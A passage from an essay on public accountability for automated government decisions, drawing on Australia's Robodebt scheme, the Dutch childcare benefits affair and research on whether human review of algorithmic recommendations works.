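The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, came closest to stopping the scheme early. When he pressed for the 2014 legal advice, officials at Social Services gave it to him but falsely told him that Human Services, the other department involved, had since changed the plan to address the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme followed the law. Ministers then cited his report against critics for two years, so his investigation did more harm than if there had been none.

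A court ended the scheme five years after the first legal warning, and only because two people sued. In the first case, Human Services recalculated the woman's debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The case also led government lawyers to ask for the Solicitor-General's advice. In the second case, the government settled, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

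The Royal Commission came very late, after a change of government, but it made officials explain themselves in detail. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours of live-streamed hearings and reported in July 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million to settle a claim that drew partly on evidence from the hearings.

Few individuals faced consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission said a misconduct inquiry examined 16 current and former officials. ACOSS, the charities' body, said the inquiry found that 12 of them had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two former department heads committed 25 of the breaches, but the commission could not punish them because they had left the public service. SBS reported that four people still in the service received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands.

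The Royal Commission also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired judge reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner then held private hearings. In March 2026, the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two retired officials had acted corruptly. Mark Withnell had misled colleagues about averaging while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the ombudsman. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to the NACC.

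The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had thought that nobody closely involved could have believed the plan no longer needed legislation, but the anti-corruption commission found that some officials honestly believed this. It also accepted that Morrison, who had 51 proposals from his portfolio in that budget, could rely on his department's assurance. He was therefore answerable for the submission as minister, but not personally at fault. The same reasoning would protect a minister who relied on a misleading summary when approving a frontier model.

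### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch parliament did much to expose the childcare benefits affair, but it had also helped cause it. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs that defrauded the benefits system, members of parliament demanded tougher action. Like the advertising staff, officials at the tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, knew what the people they answered to wanted. They set up a team to look for fraud and stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, might have to repay a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

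By the time the cabinet resigned, the government estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered, and the number later grew. The authority also used a self-learning model to choose applications for closer checks. The model raised the risk scores of applicants who were not Dutch citizens, a practice the Dutch data protection regulator found discriminatory in 2020.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation that August. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at RTL and Trouw kept reporting. Ministers' answers were often late or incomplete, and parliament did not receive Palmen's memo until October 2020.

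A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public that November. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blamed the tax authority and successive ministers. It also blamed parliament for the harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding the authority's strict reading of it. The highest administrative court did not abandon that reading until October 2019.

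The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, but an election was already due in March. Most ministers stayed on as caretakers. Mark Rutte's party won the most seats, and he formed another government a year after the resignation. Eric Wiebes, who had earlier overseen the tax authority, left at once, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as leader of his party. Also in January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

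The affair had a more lasting effect on what parliament gets to see. The cabinet ended the Rutte doctrine, its practice of withholding officials' advice to ministers from parliament. Since July 2021 ministers have published the memos behind their letters to parliament. Ministers had good reason to expect suspicion, because cabinet minutes released in April 2021 showed them complaining about critical members of their own parties and discussing how much to tell parliament. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in February 2024 that a similar injustice could happen again.

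### Can a person check the machine?

After scandals like these, lawmakers often require a person to review what the system recommends. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people usually cannot do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often cannot tell the two apart. He also argued that the rules make faulty systems look safe and shift blame from the leaders who bought them to the employees who approve their recommendations. Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision in higher-risk cases is open to the same criticism.

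The Dutch affair gives Green some support. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials reviewed the applications that the model scored as high-risk, but nobody told them the reasons for the scores. A reviewer in that position has little to go on except the high score.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands trusted an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's, and found no sign that they did. In one sample, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. But 1,345 civil servants who took a similar test shortly after the benefits affair did not show this bias. The researchers think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, public accountability changed how officials who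 were not involved in the affair made decisions, although the study could not show how long the effect lasted.

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system built to discriminate as a fair one. The participants were not government officials, and the experiment did not use a frontier model that could generate arguments for its recommendations.

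Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the system. Officials would therefore have to explain their decision before committing to it, which is the timing the experiments support. But the review depends on an honest description of the system, and the Robodebt proposal went through cabinet without mentioning averaging.

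Robodebt also shows that Green's criticism does not apply to every kind of human involvement, because a person who can look for new evidence is a better safeguard than one who only sees a score. Before the scheme, the compliance officers who handled reviews had time to investigate and the legal power to get payslips, and they used averaging only as a last resort. The scheme became far more harmful once the government removed most of that work to save money.

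### What accountability costs

Accountability takes time, and it can make officials too cautious. In another experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked people whether to allow a drug that would help many patients but harm a few. People who had to justify their choice were more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, particularly if the drug was not yet on the market. An official deciding whether to introduce an AI system is in a similar position. A committee may summon her if the system wrongly stops payments, but it probably will not summon her if honest claimants wait months for decisions that a good model could have sped up.

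Officials also learn what auditors check. Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz studied public purchasing in Chile, where auditors had more rules to check in an auction than in a direct contract. After an audit, agencies used fewer auctions and more direct contracts, presumably the opposite of what the auditors wanted. An AI rule that requires ten documents for a high-impact system and none for a pilot could similarly lead agencies to run more pilots.

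Fear of blame can also stop officials from asking questions or writing down the answers. The Robodebt overview records that Human Services never took delivery of a critical report it had commissioned from PricewaterhouseCoopers, although the anti-corruption commission found that the department's head had not acted corruptly in the matter. Unfinished legal advice was similarly useful to officials, who could treat it as unsettled.

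These drawbacks look small next to the harm Robodebt caused. The anti-corruption commission thought that, with competent, independent legal advice before the cabinet decision, the scheme would very probably have gone ahead only with new legislation, if at all. Even a careful legal opinion would have taken only weeks, while the government raised unlawful debts for more than four years.

But Robodebt and the Dutch affair are well known because they went wrong. There is no royal commission when a lawyer stops a bad scheme in draft, or when officials abandon a useful one because they fear blame. The two cases show how accountability can fail and roughly how much damage results when it comes late, but not how often early checks prevent harm or how many good projects they delay.

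Some remedies take so little effort that they are worth adopting despite that uncertainty. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to cabinet with the proposal, and that the ombudsman keep a log of dealings with a department under investigation. By February 2026 the government had told the anti-corruption commission that both were in place. The Royal Commission also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. That would have made it harder to shelve the 2018 advice, though an official who suspects the answer will be unwelcome can still avoid asking a lawyer.
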